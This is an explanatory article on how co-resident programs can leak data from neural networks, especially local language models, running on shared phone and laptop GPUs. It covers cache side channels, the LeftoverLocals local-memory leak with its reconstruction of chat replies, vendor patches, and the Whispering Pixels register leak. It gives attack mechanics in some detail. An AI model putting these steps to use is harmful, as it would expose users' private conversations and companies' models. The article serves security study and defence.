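# Confidentiality of neural networks running on shared phone and laptop GPUs

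## How phones and laptops share a GPU, and what an attacker could want from a neural network

A local language model runs on the user's phone or laptop instead of a company's servers. Programs such as Ollama and llama.cpp load the model from disk, and the user's text and the model's reply stay on the machine. Many people choose this for privacy. *I Know What You Said* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites Samsung's 2023 ban on staff use of generative AI tools, which came after confidential company data had ended up in a cloud service. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) gives health care and finance as examples of fields where regulation typically limits what data may leave the device.

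Even when text never leaves a device, other software is running on that device too. Suppose someone asks a local chat model about a medical diagnosis while a photo editor is open in another window. The model does most of its arithmetic on the graphics processor (GPU) because it can carry out thousands of multiplications at once. The photo editor uses the same GPU for its filters. The editor is a co-resident process, meaning a program that runs on the same device as the neural network and has no special privileges. Can such a program find out what the person typed, what the model answered, or the numbers that make up the model?

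### Inside the GPU

A GPU consists of compute units, each a group of simple processors with some memory of its own. *LeftoverLocals*, the security firm Trail of Bits' 2024 disclosure of leaks from GPU memory, lists 84 compute units for the AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a desktop graphics card, and 8 for the Qualcomm Adreno 740, a phone GPU.

Programs use the GPU by sending it kernels, which are small programs that many threads run at once, each on its own piece of the data. The threads form workgroups, and all threads in a workgroup run on the same compute unit.

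While a kernel runs, its data can be in several places. Registers are the fastest and smallest, and each thread has its own. A thread adding up a long series of products keeps the running total in a register. Local memory is a small, fast memory inside the compute unit, usually between 16 and 64 KB, shared by the threads of a workgroup. It is separate from the device's main memory. The running kernel manages it, and programmers use it to hold values that many threads need repeatedly. The Radeon card has 84 compute units with 64 KB of local memory each, a little over 5 MB in total.

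Caches also hold copies of data close to the processors, but the hardware fills them automatically with whatever a program has recently read from main memory. Main memory is far larger and slower. A language model's weights, the trained numbers that define the model, normally stay there until a kernel needs them.

Kernels from different programs take turns on the GPU. According to Trail of Bits, a GPU generally runs one kernel to completion before starting the next, since most kernels are short and interrupting one adds a lot of overhead. A layer of a neural network is usually one or more kernels, so a model with about thirty layers runs in a long series of short bursts, and a kernel from the photo editor can run in any of the gaps. That kernel then gets the same compute units, with the same registers and local memory, that the model was using a moment earlier. Under the usual GPU programming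 rules, values in local memory aren't guaranteed to survive from one kernel to the next, but they don't have to be erased either. Whether they remain depends on the hardware and on the driver, the software through which programs send work to the GPU.

### One memory for the whole chip

A separate graphics card has its own memory chips, and data has to cross a bus to reach them. Apple's *Adjusting for GPU memory bandwidth tradeoffs* lists a 16-lane PCI Express connection as having four times the bandwidth of Thunderbolt 3. Phones and many laptops instead have an integrated GPU, which is on the same chip or in the same package as the CPU and uses the system's main memory. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) classes Intel's built-in graphics and the Arm and Qualcomm GPUs in phones as integrated.

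Unified memory is main memory that the CPU, the GPU and other processors on one chip all use. Apple's *hasUnifiedMemory* describes a property that programmers on Apple devices can check to see whether the GPU shares all of its memory with the CPU. On Apple's own chips, GPU data is stored in this shared memory by default, according to Apple's *MTLStorageMode.shared*. Sharing memory saves copying, but the operating system still decides which process may use which part of it, so programs can't automatically read each other's data.

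The caches are the bigger problem for confidentiality. Some chips have a cache between main memory and all the processors, so reads by the GPU leave traces in hardware that the CPU also uses. Apple's M1, a chip for laptops and small desktop computers, has such a system-level cache. A separate graphics card has its own caches, which a program on the CPU cannot observe as directly.

### What process isolation promises

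The operating system gives each process its own address space. It maintains a table that translates every address the process uses, and that table has no entries for other processes' private memory. A photo editor therefore cannot read a chat program's private memory through the CPU.

GPU drivers have to extend this guarantee to the GPU. Vulkan is a widely used interface for running GPU kernels, maintained by the industry consortium Khronos. The *Fundamentals* chapter of the Vulkan 1.3 specification requires implementations to uphold, for every memory allocation, whatever the operating system guarantees about one process seeing another's memory. If the system always hands out memory filled with zeros, for example, the driver must do the same with the GPU memory it controls.

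The obligation goes no further than the operating system's own guarantees, unless an app turns on a feature that explicitly offers more. It also concerns the contents of memory. Trail of Bits took it to cover local memory, which seems the natural reading, and concluded that several platforms violated it. But a driver could comply fully and still let a program time its own memory accesses, and those timings can depend on what another program has done. Wang and Oswald also observe that GPUs have historically lacked the strict memory isolation of CPUs, which makes data left behind by earlier programs a bigger problem on GPUs.

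### One token's way through the model

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A tokenizer on the CPU splits the user's prompt into tokens and replaces each with a whole number, its position in the model's vocabulary. Most developers publish their tokenizers, so anyone who learns the numbers can turn them back into text.

Each number then selects a row of the embedding table, which holds one row of numbers for each token. If *W* is the table and *t* the token's number, the model reads row *W*[*t*]. *SLAC* (Xu, Roy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the table for TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, has 32,000 rows of 4 KB each, or about 131 MB in total. Only the rows for tokens in the text pass into a cache.

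Which processor reads the row, and so where an attacker has to look, depends on the software. Gao and colleagues report that in the mainstream programs for local use, the CPU does this lookup by default, even when the GPU computes the layers. In the PyTorch set-up that Xu and colleagues ran on an M1, the GPU does it.

The model uses the embedding to compute activations, the intermediate values between input and output. Every layer multiplies the activations it receives by its weights. The weights come from main memory through the caches, and a well-optimised kernel copies blocks of weights and activations into local memory, where many threads can use them. The kernel adds up the products in registers, then writes the results to main memory, because the next layer runs as a new kernel and local memory is not guaranteed to keep its contents between kernels.

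The last layer multiplies its input *h* by a weight matrix *U*. The product *z* = *Uh* contains one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the program uses these scores to pick the next token. On the desktop card that Trail of Bits used, with a model of 7 billion parameters, *U* took up about 128 MB and *h* only about 4 KB. The whole of *h* fits into local memory, and a fast kernel will put it there because it is multiplied by every row of *U*.

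The chosen token is again a number, which a detokenizer looks up in another table to get the piece of text that appears in the chat window. *Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2026) notes that this table is in CPU memory while the model's parameters typically stay on the GPU, and that programs do the lookup after every token so that the reply can appear as it forms.

Text generation has two phases. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, and the embedding lookups for its tokens overlap in no useful order. During decoding, it generates the reply one token at a time. It must look up each new token in the embedding table before it can compute the next, so it reads the table's rows in the order of the reply, at fairly regular intervals. An attacker who could see which rows were being read would recover the reply in order, but the prompt's words out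 of order.

### Three secrets

The text is the most obvious secret and generally the one that matters to the user. Activations are also sensitive if the attacker has the weights, even though they are just a few thousand numbers with no evident meaning. Anyone who holds the activations *h* and the weight matrix *U* can repeat the multiplication *z* = *Uh* and see which tokens score highest, which comes close to reading the reply as the model generates it.

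Only some models have secret weights. Anyone can download Llama or Gemma, so an attacker has no reason to steal their weights from a laptop, and one who recognises the model can get *U* from the public download. A company that ships its own unpublished model inside an app has reason to protect the weights, because anyone who copies them has a copy of the product.

### Who might try to read them

The weakest attacker here is an unprivileged app that runs only on the CPU. It can execute ordinary instructions, measure time very precisely and open files that any app may open. If the model runs as a local server, the app can often send it prompts too. Weiss and colleagues point out that Ollama, by default, accepts prompts from any process on the machine. The app cannot see anyone else's conversations this way, but it can study how the model responds to text it chooses.

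An app with GPU access can do all that and also send kernels to the GPU. Doing so through Vulkan, OpenCL or Apple's Metal typically requires no extra privilege, so almost any program installed on a laptop could be this attacker. Phones are somewhat stricter. Trail of Bits could not get a background app to run GPU work while another app was in the foreground, but they could run two apps side by side or switch quickly between them.

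A hostile operating system, or a device owner with full control of the machine, can read a process's memory directly and has little need for subtle measurements. Keeping secrets from such an attacker requires something like a trusted execution environment, which uses hardware to isolate memory and execution so that the main operating system cannot read them.

The user of a chat model worries about other apps and mostly has to trust the operating system, unless malware has taken it over. The company that owns an unpublished model worries about the device owner, who is very often the same user. Protecting one may therefore not protect the other. For example, a scheme that encrypts the weights to hide them from the device owner might not stop a photo editor from reading the model's activations.

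Researchers have given these concerns unequal attention. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 papers from 2019 to 2025 on attacking and defending models that run on devices. About a quarter of the attack papers and half of the defence papers dealt with theft of intellectual property. A count of papers is a crude measure, but it suggests that there are fewer ways to protect a user's text than a company's model.

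### Reading data and inferring it

An attacker can get at these secrets in two quite different ways. The first is to read leftover data, which are values that one program leaves in hardware and another program can read because nothing cleared them. This gives the attacker at least some of the actual values. Erasing the memory before another program can use it is, in principle, a simple fix.

A side channel is a physical or timing effect of a computation from which an attacker can infer secret data. Tromer, Osvik and Shamir (2009), in *Efficient Cache Attacks on AES, and Countermeasures*, explained how this gets around process isolation on a CPU. The operating system protects the data in the cache, but it does not fully hide which parts of the cache a program has used. On a Linux computer, they recovered the full key of an encrypted disk partition from 65 milliseconds of measurements during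 800 writes, using a program that accessed only its own memory. Clearing memory does not prevent this kind of attack, because the attacker never reads the victim's memory.

Some parts of a language model are more exposed to cache measurements than others. An ordinary layer reads all of its weights whatever the prompt is, so the addresses it uses reveal almost nothing about the text. (Mixture-of-experts models are an exception, because they select different weights for different tokens.) In the embedding table and the detokenizer's table, each row corresponds to a token, so an attacker who learns which row the program read also learns the token, even if the table's contents are entirely public.

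### Cache sets, Prime+Probe and Flush+Reload

A cache stores memory in fixed blocks called lines, and it groups the lines into sets. A given block of memory can go only into one particular set. In the simple scheme that Tromer and colleagues describe, a cache with *S* sets and lines of *B* bytes puts the block at address *a* into set

⌊*a* / *B*⌋ mod *S*

and if each set has room for *W* lines, the cache holds *S* × *W* × *B* bytes. Once a set is full, a new block pushes out an old one.

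Suppose a toy cache has 4 sets of two 64-byte lines, or 512 bytes in total. The embedding table starts at address 0 and has 64-byte rows, so the row for token 5 starts at address 320. Since 320 / 64 = 5 and 5 mod 4 = 1, the row can only be cached in set 1.

In Prime+Probe, the attacker first fills all eight lines with its own data. The model then reads the row for token 5, which pushes one of the attacker's lines out of set 1. The attacker reads its data again and times each access. Accesses to sets 0, 2 and 3 are fast, but at least one access to set 1 is slow because the data has to come from main memory. The attacker concludes that the model used a row belonging to set 1, so the token was 1, 5, 9, 13 or any other number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. This rules out three quarters of the vocabulary but does not identify the exact token.

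Real caches are larger and more complicated than the toy example. Xu and colleagues found that the M1's 8 MB system-level cache has 4,096 sets, each with 16 lines of 128 bytes. The chip hashes many address bits to choose the set, so an attacker has to work out by experiment which addresses map to the same set. A row of a real embedding table also covers many cache lines, rather than the single line in the toy example.

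Flush+Reload gives the attacker narrower but more certain information. It works when the attacker and victim use the same physical copy of some memory, which is common because operating systems often keep only one copy of a library or file that several programs have open. The attacker removes one line of this memory from the cache, waits briefly, and times how long the line takes to reload. If the load is fast, another program must have fetched the line in the meantime.

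Yarom and Falkner, in *FLUSH+RELOAD*, timed loads on a desktop computer with an Intel processor. Loads from the cache nearest the core took 44 processor cycles, and over 98% of loads from main memory took between 270 and 290. A line that the victim has used would come from a more distant cache, which adds 22 to 39 cycles, so they set the threshold at 120 cycles. In the toy example, suppose that the table comes from a file both programs have open and that the attacker watches the row for token 5. A reload of 75 cycles means the model has used that row. A reload of 280 cycles means it probably has not, though the attacker can miss an access that overlaps with the reload. The opposite error also occurs, when the processor fetches a line early on a guess that the program will need it.

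Flush+Reload can pick out a single row, but it needs shared memory and a way to remove a chosen line from the cache. Prime+Probe needs no shared memory, but its results are ambiguous, and every other program that uses the same cache sets adds noise. In practice, the choice of attack often depends on what the attacker's and victim's programs share. Gao and colleagues assume that the attacker can open the model file for reading, or can reach the same pages through a system that merges identical memory. Weiss and colleagues assume only that the programs share library code, which is the default on modern operating systems.

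Before trying an attack on a real model, researchers often measure how much information a leak can carry by building a covert channel between two cooperating programs, both of which they write themselves. In the version that Xu and colleagues built on the M1, a sender on the GPU fills a cache set to transmit a 1 and leaves it alone to transmit a 0, while a receiver on the CPU primes and probes that set. This test gives the channel's speed in bits per second and its error rate. The conditions are favourable because the sender uses the cache as clearly as possible and keeps to an agreed schedule. A language model does neither, so a covert channel's speed doesn't show how fast an attacker could read someone's conversation.

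## LeftoverLocals: data left in GPU local memory

*CUDA Leaks* (Di Pietro, Lombardi and Villani, 2013) showed that one process could read data another had left in a GPU's local memory. It tested two NVIDIA cards, a Tesla C2050 for computing clusters and a GeForce GT 640 for desktop PCs. One process copied a series of increasing numbers into local memory 50 times, while a second process read that memory whenever its turn came. The second process got exactly the same numbers in the same order. This worked only while the first process was still alive, because NVIDIA's software zeroed local memory before a process exited.

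The cards' main memory also leaked data. A program that requested as much memory as a finished program had used could receive the finished program's data. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *Stealing Webpages Rendered on Your Browser by Exploiting GPU Vulnerabilities*, found that widely used NVIDIA and AMD GPUs allocated memory without clearing it. They could use data left by the Chromium and Firefox browsers to infer which web pages someone had visited, with up to 95.4% accuracy.

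Three years later, *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (Zhou, Diao and colleagues, 2017) reported recovering the images themselves from desktop graphics cards. The researchers recovered all 29 photographs that a test program had left in a card's memory. When they opened a Gmail inbox in Chrome and then closed the browser, they recovered 113 pieces of the page, some of which showed the senders and first words of emails. They also recovered an account balance and a credit card number left by a banking site. At the time, they knew of no major GPU vendor that had released a patch for the vulnerabilities reported earlier.

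None of these attacks targeted a neural network, and most concerned separate graphics cards. Wang and Oswald also list a flaw in an Intel integrated GPU, which did not clear its registers or local memory when it switched between programs. They add that vendors have since patched many of these leaks.

In 2023 Tyler Sorensen, a researcher at Trail of Bits, checked whether current GPUs still leaked local memory, this time testing models from many makers. Trail of Bits reported the results in September 2023 to CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, and published them on 16 January 2024. The flaw is called LeftoverLocals and is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2023-4969.

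### The writer and the listener

The test runs two programs, a writer and a listener, as separate processes. The writer repeatedly fills the GPU's local memory with a known number, such as 123. The listener runs a kernel that copies whatever is already in local memory to main memory, without writing anything to local memory first. The listener's CPU code then searches the copy for the number, and the device leaks if the number reliably appears there.

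Nothing checks for such a read at runtime or logs it. The listening kernel can be fewer than ten lines long and barely slows the device. According to Trail of Bits, users have very few ways to notice that a program is stealing data like this or has done so in the past.

Trail of Bits ran the test through Vulkan, OpenCL and Apple's Metal, with these results:

| Device | Type | What the listener read |
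|---|---|---|
| Apple iPhone 12 Pro (A14 chip) | phone | the writer's values |
| Apple iPad Air, 3rd generation (A12) | tablet | the writer's values |
| Apple MacBook Air (M2) | laptop | the writer's values |
| Android phone with Snapdragon 8 Gen 2 | phone | the writer's values |
| Android phone with Snapdragon 835 | phone | the writer's values |
| AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT | desktop card | the writer's values |
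| AMD Radeon RX 6700 XT | desktop card | the writer's values |
| AMD Ryzen 7 5700G | desktop processor with integrated GPU | the writer's values |
| Google Pixel 6 and Pixel 7 (Arm GPUs) | phones | other non-zero values |
| Samsung Galaxy Tab A (Arm GPU) | tablet | other non-zero values |
| NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4070 | desktop card | zeros |
| Intel NUC | small desktop computer | zeros |
| Motorola phone (Imagination GPU) | phone | zeros |

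The disclosure gives the total as 11 devices from seven GPU vendors, but its tables list 14. The three devices with Arm GPUs may explain the difference. Arm examined the non-zero values and told CERT/CC that they came from the listener's own process, so no data had passed between programs.

Eight devices leaked data, including phones, a tablet, a laptop and desktop hardware. The clean results are weaker evidence than the leaks, because one device can't represent everything a company makes. For example, the Motorola phone, which has an Imagination GPU, returned only zeros, but Google then saw the leak on other Imagination devices. NVIDIA said its products were unaffected, and Trail of Bits suggests that earlier research on NVIDIA cards may have made the company aware of the problem.

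### How much leaks

The listener can copy all of the GPU's local memory each time it runs, so larger GPUs leak more. The 84 compute units of the Radeon RX 7900 XT, at 64 KB each, give:

84 × 65,536 bytes = 5,505,024 bytes, or about 5.5 MB

Even if each of the 8 compute units in the Adreno 740 phone GPU had 64 KB of local memory, the listener would read only about half a megabyte at a time.

Trail of Bits attacked WizardLM, a public language model with 7 billion parameters, on the Radeon card. They describe the model as having roughly 33 layers. If the listener runs after every layer, it can copy 5.5 MB each time, or about 181 MB in one pass through the model, which is the figure the disclosure gives for each query.

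That figure is the leak's capacity. The amount of useful information is smaller because some of the memory will be empty or hold duplicates. But the model makes a new pass for every token of its reply, so a listener that keeps running during a long answer can copy far more than 181 MB, though many of the weights it copies will be repeats.

### Identifying the model from fragments

To turn leaked activations into text, the attacker needs the weights of the model's output layer. Anyone can download these if the model is public, so the attacker first identifies which model the victim is running.

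A kernel works through a large matrix in small blocks, or tiles, and each new pair of weight and input tiles overwrites the last pair in local memory. When the kernel ends, the final tiles remain in local memory, where the listener can read them. Trail of Bits estimates that the listener can get about 2.5 MB of weights and 2.5 MB of inputs for each layer, or roughly 80 MB of weights in one pass.

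The share of the model this represents depends on how the weights are stored. Seven billion weights at 16 bits each take up 14 GB, so 80 MB would be about 0.6% of the model. The file used in the experiment was compressed to about 5 bits per weight, or about 4.4 GB, and 80 MB of that would be just under 2%. The true share is probably lower, since a kernel often unpacks compressed weights into larger numbers before multiplying them. If the tiles held 32-bit numbers, 80 MB would contain 20 million weights, or 0.3% of the total.

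An attacker trying to steal an unpublished model would therefore get only fragments of it. Listening for longer might not recover much more. Di Pietro and colleagues found that NVIDIA's software assigned work to the compute units in a fixed order, and if AMD's does something similar, the same tiles would be left over in every pass.

But 20 million weights are plenty for recognising a public model. Even a few hundred consecutive weights would be very unlikely to match an unrelated model by chance. Trail of Bits considered recognising the model straightforward and assumed it would work, so their demonstration does not show how well it works. Public models come in many versions, with slightly different training or compression. An attacker might have trouble telling similar versions apart, but the wrong one might still be good enough to read most of the text. The attacker could sometimes skip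 this step, for example if the victim's app comes with only one model.

### Capturing the output layer's input

The attacker now has the output layer's weight matrix *U* and needs the activations *h* that the layer multiplies by it. According to Trail of Bits' slides for a 2024 conference talk, *U* has 32,001 rows and 4,096 columns, and *h* is a list of 4,096 numbers.

These dimensions don't match the sizes given earlier from the original disclosure, about 4 KB for *h* and 128 MB for *U*. The 4,096 numbers in *h* would take up 4 KB only at one byte each. The disclosure describes them as floating-point values, which normally take 2 or 4 bytes each, so *h* should be 8 or 16 KB. Similarly, *U* has 32,001 × 4,096 weights, or about 131 million, which would take up roughly 128 MB only at one byte each. Both figures seem to be counts of numbers mislabelled as bytes.

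The attack still works with the corrected sizes. A 16 KB vector fits in the 64 KB of local memory in each compute unit on the Radeon card, while *U* is too big for the whole GPU's local memory in any common format. The difference could matter on a smaller GPU. If each compute unit had only 16 KB of local memory, the vector would fill it, and a kernel might have to load the vector in parts. The listener would then find only the last part.

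On the Radeon card, the listener could capture the whole vector *h*. It also had to distinguish *h* from the data left behind by every other layer. In the leaked memory, *h* appeared as a block of floating-point numbers of a characteristic length, with zeros on both sides. Trail of Bits found that this pattern nearly always came from the output layer, though they expect it would need adjusting for other models and GPUs.

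The attacker then computes *z* = *Uh* using its own copy of the weights and picks the token with the highest score. Repeating this for each new token produces a running transcript of the reply. The attack does not recover the user's prompt, but a reply about, for example, a particular drug's side effects reveals a good deal about the question.

### Duplicate, missing and similar tokens

Most mistakes in the transcript came from timing. The listener has to run after the output layer and before another kernel overwrites the local memory. If it runs twice before the model computes its next token, it captures the same vector twice and the transcript repeats a word. If it runs too late, the vector is gone and a word is missing. Sometimes the listener misidentified data from another layer as *h*, which produced a junk token.

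Other errors produced words related to the correct one. In the published demonstration, the listener printed "Facebook" where the model had written something else, in a text that also mentioned companies such as Google and Amazon. Trail of Bits explains that the listener had captured a slightly corrupted vector. Tokens with similar meanings tend to have similar rows in *U*, so a small error in *h* is more likely to produce a related word than a random one.

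In a toy model, *h* has two numbers and the vocabulary has three words. The rows of *U* are (1, 0.2) for "Google", (0.9, 0.6) for "Facebook" and (−1, 0.5) for "river". If the true *h* is (3, 0.5), the scores are 3.1, 3.0 and −2.75, and the model writes "Google". If the listener captures (3, 1) instead, the scores become 3.2, 3.3 and −2.5, and the listener reads "Facebook". "River" scores far lower than the other two in both cases.

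Random sampling is another possible source of error, even with a perfect copy of *h*. Many chat programs choose at random among high-scoring tokens to make the text more varied. The attacker sees the scores but not the random choice, so they will sometimes pick a different word from the one on the victim's screen.

Trail of Bits describe the transcript as more than sufficient to uncover the reply, and their published example supports this. They list the kinds of error but not how often each occurred, so there is no accuracy rate to compare with those of other attacks.

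### What the attack needed

Trail of Bits made the victim's software easier to attack in one respect. They ran llama.cpp with OpenCL, and its own kernel for multiplying a matrix by a vector stored partial sums in local memory rather than *h*. They replaced this kernel with one that loads the whole vector into local memory, as guides to fast GPU programming recommend.

This change was significant because unmodified llama.cpp would not have left *h* where the listener could read it directly. The researchers say a more complex method using linear algebra would have worked with the original kernel. That seems plausible in principle, since each partial sum is an equation linking known weights to unknown values of *h*. But they did not demonstrate it, and an attacker would need to capture enough sums to solve for all 4,096 values.

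Whether a chat program exposes its text therefore depends on details of its kernels that hardly any user could check. A developer who moves *h* into local memory to make a kernel faster could expose the text without noticing, and a later rewrite could end the exposure. The flaw in the hardware and driver remains in either case, and it also exposes other programs that keep sensitive data in local memory.

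The reconstruction ran on a desktop card. In the published test, one process on the MacBook Air could read another's values, which is the main thing the attack requires. Laptops like this were probably the most exposed personal devices, because desktop operating systems let several programs use the GPU at once, even in the background. The researchers also observed the leak on Linux servers with several users, and between Docker containers, which administrators use to keep programs apart on one machine.

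The evidence for a practical attack is weaker on phones. The writer's values leaked on the iPhone and on both Qualcomm phones, but the listener could not run there in the background. To read a chat, the listener must capture *h* after each token, many times per second, so an app that the user has to bring to the front by hand would miss nearly all of the values. An attack during split-screen use is more realistic, but Trail of Bits did not report recovering a chat that way. A listener that ran in a browser through WebGPU got only zeros, even on devices that leaked data to ordinary programs.

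### Why a separate clearing kernel fails

Overwriting local memory with zeros after each kernel can prevent the leak, but only if it happens before another program's kernel runs. Trail of Bits found that Mesa, an open-source set of graphics drivers for Linux, already cleared local memory on AMD GPUs after a program's kernel had run. But it did this with a separate kernel, which had to wait in the queue like any other.

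A separate kernel that clears local memory after the model's kernel finishes may run too late. If a listener's kernel has entered the queue between them, it runs first and copies the model's data before the clearing kernel overwrites it with zeros. To be safe, the model's kernel and the clearing must form one indivisible step that no other program's kernel can interrupt.

A developer can add instructions to the end of the model's own kernels that overwrite local memory with zeros, as Di Pietro and colleagues proposed in 2013. This is awkward in practice because a compiler may remove the instructions as useless if nothing in the program reads the zeros. The developer has to prevent this and then confirm that the finished code still contains them. A chat program's kernels may also come from an optimised library written by somebody else. A user who downloads a chat app can't realistically do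 any of this, and Trail of Bits argue that the fix belongs at a lower level, such as the driver.

Clearing memory should take little time if the hardware or driver does it well. Di Pietro and colleagues added this step to a simple kernel that sums two lists of numbers. The kernel took 0.27 milliseconds longer on the Tesla card and 1.66 milliseconds longer on the GeForce, regardless of how much memory they cleared. They concluded that clearing would not noticeably affect performance.

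That conclusion may not hold for a language model, which runs many short kernels for every token. Even with only one kernel per layer, 33 layers would add 33 × 0.27, or about 9 milliseconds per token on the Tesla, and about 55 milliseconds on the GeForce. A model that writes 20 tokens per second takes 50 milliseconds for each, so the added time on the GeForce would more than double the time per token.

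But these measurements probably overstate how long the clearing itself takes. The delay was longer on the GeForce, which had 32 KB to clear, than on the Tesla, which had 672 KB, so something other than writing zeros must account for most of it. A compute unit that can write 128 bytes per cycle needs 512 cycles to clear 64 KB, which is roughly a quarter of a microsecond at 2 GHz, and all compute units can do this at the same time. The NVIDIA and Intel devices in the 2023 tests returned only zeros, and Trail of Bits infers that these vendors already clear local memory between kernels.

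### The patches

Imagination released a fix in version 23.3 of its driver kit, which its customers received in December 2023. Qualcomm had a firmware patch by January 2024, but only for some devices. Both companies supply parts to phone makers, which have to send the update to their own customers. Qualcomm told users to install security updates when their device makers offer them, but this is little help to users whose phones no longer get updates. On the day of the disclosure, Google added protections for AMD and Qualcomm GPUs to ChromeOS, the operating system on Chromebook laptops.

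Microsoft, by contrast, told CERT/CC that the behaviour was "by design" and closed the case, which left Windows users dependent on the GPU vendors' drivers. The CERT/CC notice was last updated on 17 January 2024, a day after publication, so it does not cover later fixes.

AMD took much longer than Imagination. AMD's security bulletin on the flaw, *GPU Memory Leaks*, dates the first driver updates to May 2024. The Windows driver for the RX 7000 series, which includes the card in the chat demonstration, followed on 5 June 2025, almost 17 months after the disclosure. When AMD last revised the bulletin, on 18 July 2025, it was still targeting October 2025 for the Windows drivers for several older series, including the integrated graphics in the Ryzen 7 5700G and in many Ryzen laptop processors.

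Installing AMD's updated driver is not enough, because the fix is a new operating mode that is off by default and that an administrator has to turn on. The mode stops different processes from running on the GPU in parallel and clears registers between them. The flaw concerns local memory, and AMD's bulletin does not explain whether "registers" includes it. AMD expects most of the slowdown to come from the loss of parallel work and less from the clearing, but gives no figures. A laptop owner who keeps every driver up to date but has not turned on this mode may therefore still be exposed in late 2026.

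Apple answered the researchers three days before publication. It told CERT/CC that it had shipped fixes with the M3 and A17 chips, so newer Macs and iPhones should be safe from this leak. Older devices are harder to judge because Apple did not tell Trail of Bits which devices had received which patches. When Trail of Bits repeated its test on 10 January 2024, the iPad Air with the A12 chip no longer leaked, but the MacBook Air with the M2 still did. Trail of Bits still listed the M2 as unpatched in its conference talk later that year.

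It is unclear whether a later macOS update protected local memory on the M2. MITRE's *CVE-2026-49269* (2026) gives some reason for doubt about Apple's older chips in general. It describes one app reading another's secret from leftover GPU registers on an M1, a flaw that Apple says affects only legacy hardware.

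## Whispering Pixels: data left in GPU registers

On the day LeftoverLocals came out, Pustelnik, Sass and Seifert (2024) at the Technical University of Berlin reported a similar flaw in a different part of the GPU. *Whispering Pixels* showed that some GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm and NVIDIA did not clear their registers before starting a new kernel, so one program's kernel could read values that another program's kernel had left there.

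A register leak can expose values that never enter local memory. For example, unmodified llama.cpp did not put the output layer's input into local memory, but a thread must load numbers into registers before it can multiply them.

Di Pietro and colleagues had used registers to steal data indirectly in 2013. Their attacking kernel requested more registers than the hardware could supply, so the GPU used main memory for the rest, and some of that memory belonged to the victim. In one case, they recovered 64 KB of a 32 MB allocation in two rounds. Whispering Pixels reads stale register values without this overflow.

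### Why the attacker has to alter compiled code

Programmers usually write kernels in a high-level language, where they name variables and a compiler chooses the registers. If the programmer forgets to give a variable a starting value, the compiler may supply one. Pustelnik and colleagues tried reading such variables on all the platforms they studied, and none of the compilers produced code that read an old register value. LeftoverLocals, by contrast, required only a few lines of ordinary GPU code.

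The compiled binary, by contrast, specifies registers directly. If an attacker edits it to copy out a register it has never written to, the GPU returns whatever value that register holds.

Editing the binary takes skill but no special permission. NVIDIA's tools can compile a kernel in advance, and the attacker can change the result before loading it. On Apple and Qualcomm devices, the compiler runs while the app is running, but it leaves the finished code in memory or in a file that the app can modify. A web page has no such access, and "Whispering Pixels" reports that Chrome, Firefox and Safari set registers to zero for graphics code from websites.

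### Four devices compared

The researchers tested a laptop, two phones and a desktop card:

| Device | Type | What another program could read | Where old values turned up | Fastest covert channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple MacBook Air (M1) | laptop | all register values | no visible pattern | 413.3 Mb/s (one figure for Apple GPUs) |
| Apple iPhone X (A11) | phone | all register values | no visible pattern | see MacBook Air |
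| Samsung Galaxy A52 (Adreno 618) | phone | all register values | in the same register as before | 19.2 Mb/s |
| NVIDIA RTX 2070 | desktop card | only values written to memory | in any register not yet written | 240.7 Mb/s |

The GPU's firmware gives each new kernel a share of a large pool of registers. On the Galaxy, a value in one of the victim's registers appeared in the register of the same name in the attacker's kernel, so the attacker could choose which value to read. On the Apple GPUs, registers that were adjacent in one kernel were unlikely to be adjacent in the next, so an attacker gets the values without knowing which register each came from.

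The NVIDIA card leaked a value only after a kernel had written it to memory, and then only for half of each batch of 32 threads. Nearly any unused register returned this data, which suggests that the values came from somewhere on the path to memory rather than from the registers themselves, though the paper does not establish this. The need for a write to memory gives a network only limited protection. The researchers found that PyTorch and tinygrad, two popular frameworks for running models, ran every layer as a separate kernel, so all activations passed between layers went through memory.

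To read leftover register data, the attacker's kernel must run on the same compute unit as the victim's, immediately after it. Programs cannot choose their compute unit, but all the GPUs tested assigned work to the units in turn. An attacker can therefore send enough work to occupy every unit and be fairly confident of reaching the victim's.

In the covert channel, the sender wrote labelled messages into a register and the receiver looked for the labels. A batch of 32 threads with 4 bytes each holds 128 bytes, and the label used 4 of them. Messages on the NVIDIA card were half as long because only half of the threads leaked. The Galaxy was slowest, mainly because setting up each kernel through OpenGL, a graphics interface, took a long time. Reading the registers took little time.

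These rates are high, since most earlier GPU covert channels carried between a few kilobits and a few megabits per second. The rates depend heavily on how the two programs divide their work. On the NVIDIA card, the rate fell from 240 to 7.8 Mb/s when the receiver used twice as many workgroups as the sender, and in some arrangements no data got through.

For an attacker, finding the right data is probably harder than copying enough of it. On the Apple GPUs, the receiver copied 82.2 gigabits per second, of which only 413 megabits were messages, or about one bit in 200. Much of the other data came from the GPU drawing the screen.

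### Part of an image on a phone

The researchers then attacked a small convolutional network, a type often used to recognise images. It has four layers and takes images of 28 by 28 pixels. Its first layer slides a set of small filters over the image, and each filter produces a new picture in which, for example, edges stand out. These pictures, called activations, still look like the original image, so an attacker can learn something from them without the weights.

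The first layer used eight workgroups, one for each filter, with 576 threads in each workgroup. Since 576 is 24 × 24, each filter seems to have covered 5 by 5 pixels, a size that fits in 24 positions across the image and 24 down.

On the Galaxy phone, the attacker matched the size of its workgroups to the victim's and read 256 consecutive values in the right order. A fixed run of zeros just before them made them easy to find. Pustelnik and colleagues report capturing up to 44.4% of one first-layer output from a single run of the network.

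The 44.4% appears to be the share of one filter's picture, since 256 / 576 is 44.4%. The whole layer produced 8 × 576 = 4,608 values, and 256 is less than 6% of those. The 44.4% is arguably the relevant figure for a spy, because all eight pictures show the same scene. The published result is partly recognisable. It is slightly distorted because the attacker had read an intermediate sum. The researchers did not measure how often a person or a program could tell what the image showed.

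On the desktop card, the attacker got strips of 16 values with gaps of 16 between them. In a picture 24 values wide, a strip that starts at the left edge of one row is followed by a strip that starts 8 columns into the next row, so the two overlap by 8 columns. Neighbouring rows of a picture tend to look alike, so the researchers put the strips back in order by choosing the arrangement in which the overlapping parts differed least.

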